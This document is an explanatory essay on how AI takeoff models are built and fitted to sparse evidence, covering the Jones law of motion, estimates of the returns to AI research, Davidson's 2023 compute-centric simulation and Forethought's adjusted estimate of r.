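# Fitting AI takeoff models to weak and sparse evidence

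## What a takeoff model is and why its evidence is thin

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A takeoff model is a set of equations with adjustable parameters that forecasts how fast and how far AI will advance during this period. Economists devised the core equations to study ordinary technological progress, and forecasters now use them to estimate what happens once AI does the research that improves AI.

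The underlying idea goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three such feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, design better chips, or build and run the factories that make chips. They expect the software loop to start first, partly because training a new model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years. A software intelligence explosion occurs if better algorithms and data make progress accelerate without more hardware.

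Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the software loop in two steps. Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, and a larger workforce produces better AI. They also list what could slow the loop down: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs can't be hurried. Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out is a quantitative question that depends on how strong these frictions are.

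Early writers had few quantities to work with. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky drew on human evolution, chess programs and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. These are loose analogies, though he warned against picking one favourite historical curve and asked for formal models that past observations could refute. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom was uncertain about the speed but found a transition of days or weeks plausible, according to a short summary in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

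### The law of motion

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity. Adapted to AI software, and with some constants left out, it reads:

growth rate of S = R^λ · S^(−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the level of AI software. R is research input, which combines L, the labour of researchers, with C, the computing power they use for experiments.

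- λ (lambda) captures people duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice the research input gives twice the pace. If λ is 0.5, it gives only about 1.4 times the pace.
- β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 30 per cent unless research input rises to compensate.
- α (alpha) is labour's share. If α is 0.75, one per cent more labour adds about 0.75 per cent to research input.

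The formula for R also implicitly assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1. This means enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power, though each unit of computing power takes more labour to replace as it gets scarcer. If the true elasticity is lower, a fixed stock of computing power caps R however many researchers there are.

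While humans do the research, L depends on hiring and C on spending. If both grow steadily, software settles into exponential growth, because the growing inputs just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Under full automation, AI systems supply the research labour L. If doubling software S lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, L is proportional to S. Substituting this into the equation and holding C fixed makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λα − β). Suppose λα is 0.6. If β is 0.5, the exponent is positive and each doubling of software takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. If β is 0.75, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer. The ratio λα/β is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In these examples r is 1.2 and 0.8 respectively.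 Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, and published ranges for r include values on both sides of 1.

Taken literally, the accelerating case predicts that software becomes infinite in a finite time, because doubling times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total (here about fifteen times the length of the first doubling). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The usual view is that some limit intervenes first, so the equation only has to hold for part of that time.

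A more awkward problem is that nobody has settled what S should measure. Software can improve by doing the same work with less computing power, or by doing work that no earlier system could do. Efficiency converts easily into labour, because if the cost of running an AI researcher halves, a company can run two for the same money. Capability is harder to convert, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption that it also scales in proportion "potentially questionable". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the two effects separate parameters, one for how much research a unit of computing power yields and one for how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. Ord points out that a model of efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion" and is probably something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

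### The world in the data and the world in the forecast

The data for estimating these exponents come almost entirely from research done by humans while computing power was growing rapidly. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports that the main efficiency series for language models runs from 2012 to 2023. Since about 2010, the computing power used to train notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months. The data therefore cover about a decade in which nearly everything grew at once.

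The forecasts concern much larger workforces than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies currently employ. Forethought's 2025 simulation starts when each researcher at an AI company is replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a human. This multiplies labour by 900, while computing power is held constant from then on. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate a larger workforce, equivalent to 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten. They divide the 10 trillion or so tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses on a task that would take a researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

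Chan and colleagues note that economists have validated this family of models on growth of a few per cent a year, and that an intelligence explosion could mean growth many times faster. Using the models for that requires extrapolating far beyond the growth rates they were tested on.

Yudkowsky had already raised the general problem, using the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical relationship may break when the conditions behind it change. Moore's law held while engineers thought at human speed, but the old timetable might not survive if the engineers themselves ran on the chips they designed. The economist Robin Hanson distrusted such arguments because they rely on underlying quantities that nobody has measured, and he preferred to extend well-measured trends. Takeoff models are a compromise between the two positions. Their builders propose a causal mechanism and use measured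 trends to set its strength, so the mechanism may depend on unmeasured quantities and the trends may break when conditions change.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, think experiments are the best way to get better evidence, and say the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic. It argues that near-term experiments would use AI that cannot yet complete the whole research loop, so finding diminishing returns would not show what happens once AI can. This objection becomes somewhat weaker as companies automate more of the work, but it still applies. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

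### What there is to go on

Efficiency trends are the most solid evidence. They track how much less computing power a new system needs to match an old one. For language models, the requirement halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson collect halving times from other areas, which vary widely. Training image recognition systems has a halving time of 9 or 16 months, depending on who did the analysis, while the figure for the video game Dota is 25 days. In a broad study of algorithms, close to half of the algorithm classes showed practically no improvement on very large problems.

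Even a good efficiency series measures only the output of research, and a takeoff model also needs a measure of the input. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note that it is unclear whether the input to chess software is the few people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. They found that in many cases no measure of research effort fitted the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

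Surveys address the forecast regime directly, but they have few respondents, who have to imagine it. In one survey that Forethought uses, five researchers estimated how much a 900-fold increase in research labour would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same researchers were asked about each source of speed-up separately, for the same scenario, the mean rose to 14.

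Benchmark trends are more plentiful. The evaluation group METR measures AI's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon doubled about every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. Chan and colleagues project from the recent trend that AI will complete projects of several months by mid-2028, but warn that benchmark success may not turn into real productivity.

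Anthropic reports that AI completed 1 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. This is the closest anyone has come to observing the conditions that takeoff models forecast, but it covers only a few months and is one company's account of itself. The share of work AI completes also doesn't show how much faster research is going, because progress may barely speed up if the remaining tasks hold everything else back.

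Other fields have longer records. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. That is a decent reason to expect β to be above zero in AI too, but it is little help in estimating how far above.

### Uncertain parameters, wrong equations and biased data

With evidence like this, a forecast can go wrong because the parameters are uncertain, the equation is wrong, or the data are biased.

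Forecasters usually start by stating a prior for each uncertain parameter, which is a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about it before using new data. Suppose someone believes only that r lies between 0.5 and 4. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times, drawing r at random from the prior each time, and records the spread of results. If every value in the range is equally likely, r is above 1 and progress accelerates in about 86 per cent of runs. If instead every doubling is equally likely, so that 0.5 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 4 each get a third of the probability, the figure is 67 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, because the range is the same and neither calculation uses any data. This is a small example of why Forethought lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the limitations of its own simulation.

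More data would help only if it were the right kind. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating the law of motion takes at least four observations of the software level, even with no noise. Steady growth also creates a problem of identifiability, which is whether data could fix a parameter's value or only some combination of parameters. If we ignore computing power, and research effort grows at 20 per cent a year while software grows at 24 per cent, the data fix only the ratio λ/β, at 1.2. A λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25 fits perfectly, and so does a λ of 0.9 with a β of 0.75. Another ten years of the same growth would not distinguish between these pairs.

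That hardly matters for predicting an eleventh year. But if labour is multiplied by 900, the growth rate of software immediately rises nearly 8-fold with λ at 0.3 and about 450-fold with λ at 0.9. Two models that match over the whole historical record therefore give growth rates that differ by a factor of almost 60 on the first day of the forecast.

A wrong equation is harder to guard against, because a simulation normally varies the numbers inside an equation but not its functional form, the type of curve or equation assumed, such as exponential or faster than exponential. Ord shows that the functional form can determine whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In the standard form, where the rate of improvement is a power of the software level, any faster-than-exponential growth does so. If a logarithmic term replaces the power, growth can still be faster than exponential without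 reaching infinity at any date.

Past data may not distinguish between two takeoff models. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to S^0.1 in one model and to 1 + 0.1·ln(S) in the other, where S is the level of software. After a hundredfold improvement in software, the two growth rates differ by less than 9 per cent. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling time, which could be anything from 5 to 14 months. In a real example, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

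Biased data can produce wrong estimates even when the equation is right. Computing power and software improved together over the past decade, so an analysis may credit researchers with gains that came from, or depended on, bigger computers. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. Crediting researchers with such gains would make past estimates of r too high for a world where computing power stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low. Nobody has measured both effects well enough to say which is larger.

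## The 2023 compute-centric model and its many parameters

In January 2023 Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy released *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a draft report that placed the research feedback loop inside a simulation of the whole economy. Epoch AI coded this simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduced a website where readers could enter their own numbers.

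Davidson wanted to estimate the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson calls the 20 per cent threshold fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

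### How the model works

The central quantity is effective compute, training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson measures it in the number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) needed to get the same result with 2020 algorithms. AI can do more tasks as the effective compute used in the largest training run increases.

AGI, at the top of this scale, is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. To estimate the compute needed to train it, Davidson relied on *Bio Anchors*, an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on trends in machine learning and analogies with biological systems. Cotra's median estimate for AI that would transform the economy was about 10^35 FLOP. Davidson multiplied this by ten, to 10^36 FLOP, because AGI is a harder target. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 ×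 10^24 FLOP.

He then had to decide how much effective compute would be enough to automate 20 per cent of tasks. He calls the difference between this and the compute needed for full automation the effective FLOP gap. His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, which puts 20 per cent automation at 10^32 FLOP. Takeoff time is roughly the gap divided by the rate at which training runs grow.

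The speed depends on growth in spending on the largest training run, computation per dollar, and software quality. Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Investment follows recent trends until a "wake-up", when AI can automate 6 per cent of tasks and investors grasp its potential. After that, inputs to hardware research grow by 17 per cent a year instead of 4, and labour in software research by 25 per cent instead of 20. The largest training run also uses a growing share of the world's chips until it reaches a cap. The model uses growth equations of the kind Jones devised to calculate how much the research improves chips and algorithms.

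Partial automation feeds back into all of this. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. Human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of its own half than humans ever did, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks hold everything back. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most

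(1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) describes how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds and makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. Diminishing returns and scarce computing power for experiments can erode these short-term effects.

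At each time step, the simulation calculates the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can automate, then updates research, output and spending accordingly. In a simple version with human investment alone, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about 8 years. Davidson found that modelling human investment more carefully lengthened this to about 12 years, and adding AI automation then shortened it to about 5.

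A few lines of algebra give nearly the same reduction. Let x be the remaining distance to full automation, starting at 1, and let speed be 1/x, so that research goes twice as fast when half the distance remains. The last fraction f of the distance then takes f²/2 units of time instead of f, which is shorter by a factor of 2/f. From 20 to 100 per cent automation, f is 0.8 and the factor is 2.5. Most of the acceleration in the best-guess scenario therefore comes from one simple assumption about automation, and the dozens of other details change it little.

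### Where the numbers came from

The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 additional ones. The table groups some important inputs by where their values come from, although several are based on both evidence and judgement.

| Input | Best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | |
| Doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of cumulative hardware research | 5 | Growth equation fitted to historical data |
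| Doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative software research | 1.25 | Efficiency trends, marked down, and a shaky estimate of spending |
| **Borrowed from economics and economic history** | | |
| Growth of hardware research after wake-up | 17% a year | Past research booms, including US defence and space research after the Second World War |
| Growth of world spending on AI chips | Doubling every 3 years | Chip revenues, factory construction times and wartime munitions production |
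| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | Weakly relevant economic evidence |
| **Guessed** | | |
| Training requirement for AGI | 10^36 FLOP | *Bio Anchors* plus a factor of ten |
| Effective FLOP gap | 10^4 | Comparisons with brains, games and language models |
| Wake-up threshold | 6% of tasks | Judgement |
| Limit on output with unlimited AGI but no extra equipment | 6 times current GDP | "Wild guess" |

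Even the measured software figure depends heavily on judgement. Most studies of particular fields found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson followed *Bio Anchors* in assuming slower progress towards AGI, with a doubling time of 2.5 years. That assumption halved the estimated returns from about 2.5 to 1.25.

For the effective FLOP gap, the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, lists eight considerations and weights each from 1 to 5. One uses studies of brain size, which suggest that a 10 per cent larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase takes about 24 steps of 10 per cent, so a brain ten times larger would add some 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a tenfold larger AI model needs a hundred times as much training, the gap is two orders of magnitude. With a narrower IQ range and a different assumption about training, the same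 data give a gap of half an order of magnitude. Comparing how much training different language tasks require suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Davidson settled on four and thought anything from one to eight plausible.

### Ten thousand simulated takeoffs

Epoch's Monte Carlo simulation ran the model 10,000 times. In each run, most parameters had an even chance of falling between Davidson's conservative value and his best guess or between his best guess and his aggressive value. The AGI training requirement came from the *Bio Anchors* distribution, with a median of about 10^36 FLOP. This figure is for 2022 algorithms on the results page but for 2020 algorithms in the report. At Davidson's assumed rate, two years of algorithmic progress changes the requirement by less than a factor of two, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

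Some draws implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of research, which Davidson considered false in 2022. The program redrew every parameter except the AGI requirement until the draws no longer implied this, and the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

AI became able to automate all cognitive tasks before 2100 in 89 per cent of runs, with a median date of 2043. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, excluding runs in which AI did not reach this point before 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch's mathematical guide, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years.

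| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Median AGI requirement cut to about 10^31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own forecast | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The simulation also put the probability of a "slow takeoff" at 74 per cent. As the researcher Paul Christiano defines the term, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff in this sense can be consistent with the three-year median, and the economy could still change faster than any in history.

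The last row of the table gives Davidson's all-things-considered forecast, which he made by adjusting the simulation's results by eye. He allowed for sudden jumps in capability, which would shorten takeoff, and for delays in deploying AI and gathering data, which would lengthen it. The median hardly changed, but the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from about 16 to about 67. By his own estimate, the simulation had left out much of the uncertainty.

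### Why correlations change the spread

Davidson correlated some of the parameters when drawing them. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research probably does too. A low AGI requirement tends to come with a small gap and fast growth in investment.

Such links can widen the range of results without changing the median. Suppose takeoff time is a distance divided by a speed, and each is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The median takeoff time is then the same whether or not the two are linked. If they are independent, takeoff time is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. If short distances always go with high speeds, the errors compound and the factor is 4. If short distances always go with low speeds, the errors cancel and no uncertainty remains.

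Davidson thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would exaggerate the extremes. But he also confined each parameter to the range between his conservative and aggressive values, which would understate the extremes. He didn't estimate which error was larger.

The redrawing step adds a correlation between the requirement and the gap. A requirement of 10^30 FLOP with a gap of eight orders of magnitude would put 20 per cent automation at 10^22 FLOP, a level that training runs had already passed. The program rejects such pairs, so low requirements end up with small gaps even if the original draws are independent.

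### Which parameters drove the results

Epoch AI's parameter importance analysis is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Epoch moved each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value, held the others fixed, and recorded the effect. Epoch calls this analysis "superficial".

The AGI training requirement mattered most for takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap, and then by the penalty for running research in parallel (λ in the law of motion) and the returns to software research. The last three parameters on Davidson's list were how much easier AI research is to automate than the wider economy, how much unautomated tasks hold back research, and the extent to which longer thinking can replace a larger training run.

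A ranking like this helps researchers decide what to study. A precise estimate of one of the minor parameters would barely change the forecast, while better data on software returns might change it a good deal. But the choice also depends on what can be measured, and the two most influential parameters were among the hardest to measure. For example, no experiment available in 2023 could reveal how much compute it would take to train AGI.

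The order also depends on the ranges Davidson chose. A parameter can rank high because the output is sensitive to it or because its range is wide. If he had overconfidently given a parameter a narrow range, it would have looked unimportant.

Changing one input at a time can also mislead because the importance of one parameter can depend on the values of the others. In the formula for the maximum gain from automation, changing ρ from −0.5 to −1 lowers the maximum from 1.95 to 1.56 when 20 per cent of tasks are automated, but from 64 to 16 when 75 per cent are. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer asked Davidson to average each effect over many settings of the other parameters, and to test parameters in pairs.

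Neither improvement would reveal a faulty equation. The code, for example, derives the compute for every level of automation from the AGI requirement and the gap. If someone decides that full automation needs a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20 per cent unchanged, the formula gives 5 per cent automation less than a tenth of its previous requirement, even though the new estimate concerned only harder tasks. In the simulation, wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier. Davidson's defence was that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20 per cent, they are probably bunched below it too. That may be true, but it is an empirical assumption built into the code, and varying the 66 parameters would never test it.

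### Objections and replies

The reviewer's most serious complaint was about the evidence for the gap. AI passed the whole human range in Go while remaining useless at many other jobs, so progress within one game is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. Several of Davidson's figures were also lower bounds, and averaging them makes no sense because the true value must exceed the largest. *Takeoff speeds report* describes the evidence from single domains and from brains as low-end estimates, but still gives it weights of 2 or 3 out of 5 in reaching the figure of four.

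The reviewer also objected that the model multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. The transformer's advantage, however, grows with training compute. The reviewer calculated that it would rise about 150-fold between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP if the measured trend continued. A few more such inventions could make the model underestimate software progress by a factor of millions, and AGI would then come sooner. But the reviewer also thought that if something like Davidson's model was right, the gap was probably larger than four and takeoff slower than he expected.

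Critics also doubted that the model should rely so heavily on growth equations with limited empirical support. Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to predict progress from research spending, and that he had used wide ranges for the returns in case the historical relationship did not hold. He conceded that the model doesn't represent companies' incentives to invest. He also encouraged Trent Kannegieter to publish a review with five arguments for later dates.

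The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, while noting that the parameters already partly reflected that decade. Epoch AI later built GATE, another economic simulation of automation, and warns users that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable than the broad patterns it produces.

### What events have overtaken

Several of the 2023 inputs are now out of date. The median simulated wake-up came in 2036, but the investment surge it was meant to represent began about a decade earlier. The model assumed a software doubling time of 2.5 years, but the later estimate for language models is about 8 months. Davidson had noted that assuming a shorter doubling time would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

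The training requirements also look too high. In the median run, AI could automate 20 per cent of AI research tasks in late 2036, and only a tenth of runs reached that level before the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August 2026 is not directly comparable, but it is hard to reconcile with a median ten years later. If the largest training run of 2022 doubled in size every six months for four years, and algorithms doubled in efficiency every eight months from 2020, effective training compute would reach about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026. That is about 1/250 of the 10^32 that Davidson assumed for automating 20 per cent of the economy. AI research may be much easier to automate than other work, as he allowed, or 10^32 may have been too high.

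Soon after the report came out, one early user ran the same simulation with different guesses: an AGI requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a gap of two orders of magnitude, and software returns of 2.5. AI then automated 4 per cent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 per cent in 2026, with runaway growth in mid-2028. A near match with one company's figure is weak support for the equations. But the run does show how much the forecast depended on the inputs, since changing three of them, including two at the top of Davidson's ranking, moved it by more than a decade.

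## Estimating the returns to AI research from historical efficiency data

The returns to research, r, were among the most influential inputs to the 2023 model, but the data behind them were weak. Several researchers have since tried to estimate r more reliably. In August 2025 Forethought settled on a median of 1.2, slightly above the threshold for accelerating progress. It reached that figure by making five adjustments to an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition software.

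Eth and Davidson describe the threshold, an r of 1, as the point where each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, but an AI workforce that has also doubled finishes it in the same time.

### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

Human researchers also find that ideas get harder to find, so economists can try to estimate r before AI takes over the work. Treat research effort as a single quantity R and take logarithms of both sides of the law of motion:

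ln(g_S) = constant + λ·ln(R) − β·ln(S)

Here g_S is the growth rate of software. If g_R is the growth rate of research effort, the right-hand side changes over time at the rate

λ·g_R − β·g_S

When software grows at a steady pace, this expression is zero, and rearranging it gives

r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

Dividing one growth rate by the other therefore gives r. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. The same data can't determine λ and β separately, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the equation true.

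The expression also shows that the naive method misestimates r when growth isn't steady. If software growth is slowing down, β·g_S is larger than λ·g_R, so the quotient overstates r, and if growth is speeding up, the quotient understates it.

Real growth is never perfectly steady, but when it is nearly steady, λ and β are still hard to tell apart. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the sample size by one minus the square of the correlation between input and output to estimate how much data is left for separating the two. For US productivity between 1948 and 2014, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three.

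The missing value, λ, starts to matter once AI does the research, because each doubling of software then multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 3 and no work is duplicated, so λ is 1 and each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the whole process takes less than three months, assuming no limit intervenes. Forethought's median assumptions replace λ with 0.3. This is a λ of 0.6, which allows for duplicated work, multiplied by 0.5 because labour is only part of the research input. With the same r of 3, each doubling then takes 87 per cent as long as the last, and the whole process takes nearly eight months. Forethought knows of no good evidence for its value of λ.

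### One growth rate per field

Erdil and colleagues studied five kinds of software: image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true), linear programming (finding the best option under a set of constraints) and chess. They also reanalysed figures for the whole US economy that the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors published in 2020.

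| Field | Period | Improvement | Measure of research | Estimate of r | Naive quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | Authors of papers | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 4.2 |
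| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | Authors of papers | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | Tests of new versions | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 1.4% a year | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) | 0.27 |

The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals. For the top four fields, the researchers had only one figure for output, the average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured input by counting everyone who had published on the subject according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. They then used Bayesian inference to update a prior on these data. The prior gave r a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 38, and for image recognition the single growth rate narrowed this to between 0.8 and 2.4. The interval for λ stayed much wider, at 0.3 to 6.

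Part of this narrowing comes from the priors, which Erdil and colleagues chose so that input and output would typically both grow exponentially. The naive quotient is correct when both grow that way, so it is not surprising that the median for image recognition, 1.44, almost equals the quotient.

Some of the growth rates are also rough, including the one for SAT solvers, the only field in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Erdil and colleagues based that rate on a sentence in another paper's abstract, which says that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware. They combined this with Moore's law, a rule of thumb that gives a two-year doubling time.

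The estimate depends just as much on the input counts. An r of 1.45 implies that the number of authors in image recognition doubled about every 13 months. The researchers counted papers that OpenAlex labels both "computer vision" and "deep learning", the use of many-layered neural networks. Such a narrow category tends to grow quickly because it starts from almost nothing. With the same efficiency data, r would be 2 if the relevant research effort really doubled every 18 months, and 0.9 if it doubled every 8 months.

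Chess is the only software field in the study with a detailed history. The data include 255 observations of the strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and daily counts of the tests that developers ran on new versions. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the naive quotient is 2.4. Fitting the law of motion to the full series gives 0.83, which is below 1, although a value slightly above 1 is within the standard error. The fitted exponents imply that growth was slowing down, and the quotient overstates r when that happens. The input here is a count of experiments rather than people, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others. But the gap between the two chess estimates is a reason for caution about the 1.4 for image recognition, which can't be checked against a comparable series.

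Bloom and co-authors estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 from the same data. Both values are far below those for most software, but the data are only weak evidence that research affected productivity. A model in which researchers make no difference fits almost as well, with a p-value of 0.13. Bloom and co-authors also looked at many other fields but dropped most of them because they could not match the research to the results. The price of light, for instance, fell because of work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up the research on all of these.

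Estimates for other fields are much higher. Eth and Davidson cite about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and 5 for recent AI chips, though these may be too high because experience and larger factories also made chips cheaper. For algorithms in general, they divide a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of roughly 7 per cent in programming jobs and computer science degrees to get 4, but they put little trust in this estimate.

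Values of r range from 0.3 to 7 across fields, so a forecaster could justify almost any r by choosing the right field. Image recognition is at least a reasonable choice, because it uses deep learning, the basis of current AI, and its data measure savings in computing power. No other kind of software in the table meets both conditions. The figures for reinforcement learning measure savings in training data instead.

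### From 1.4 to 1.2

In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the image recognition estimate and adjust it to describe AI systems improving themselves on a fixed amount of hardware.

| Step | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition estimate | | 1.4 | One growth rate and a count of authors |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Judgement between two sets of indirect evidence |
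| Methods applied after initial training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured trends, with a debatable interpretation |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Judgement about distant limits |

The first adjustment is needed because the 1.4 concerns the computing power needed for training, whereas a takeoff model requires an estimate of how much research AI can do. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model with the same hardware. Running this model also takes about 30 per cent less computing power than if the company had reached the same capability by training with more hardware. Forethought estimates how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as one doubling in training efficiency. Small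 machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2.

Post-training methods include fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Eth and Davidson had thought these methods might raise r by a factor of up to 2. They cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that the methods were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3 each year, compared with 2.8 for better training algorithms. Forethought chose a factor of 1.45 without showing a calculation, and warns that the gains may run out if the underlying model stays the same.

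Adjusting for fixed computing power lowers r from 4 to 3. Forethought keeps this adjustment small because the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of computing power, so researchers can't run more of these experiments than before. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

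The law of motion provides a check on the size of this cut. Past research input grew at α times the growth rate of labour plus (1 − α) times that of computing power, and only the labour term keeps growing once hardware is fixed. Forethought's median value for α is 0.5. If labour and computing power had grown equally fast, r should fall by half instead of a quarter, which would make the final figure 0.8. A cut of a quarter is right only if the computing power that mattered for experiments grew a third as fast as labour. That is conceivable given Forethought's point about large experiments, but nobody has measured that growth rate.

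The next step adjusts r for fixed hardware. As computers grew, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. That source of gains disappears when hardware is fixed. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach one fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, compared with 9 months in the Epoch AI analysis behind the 1.4. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16. It acknowledges that this may lower r slightly too much, because the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time. It also applies the ratio to all of r, including the gains from post-training, although both trends come from training image recognition systems.

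The last step assumes that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and that r falls linearly to zero over that range. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would therefore reduce r by three tenths. No data on AI support the assumption of a linear decline, and Forethought accepts that returns could hold up until shortly before the limit or collapse long before it.

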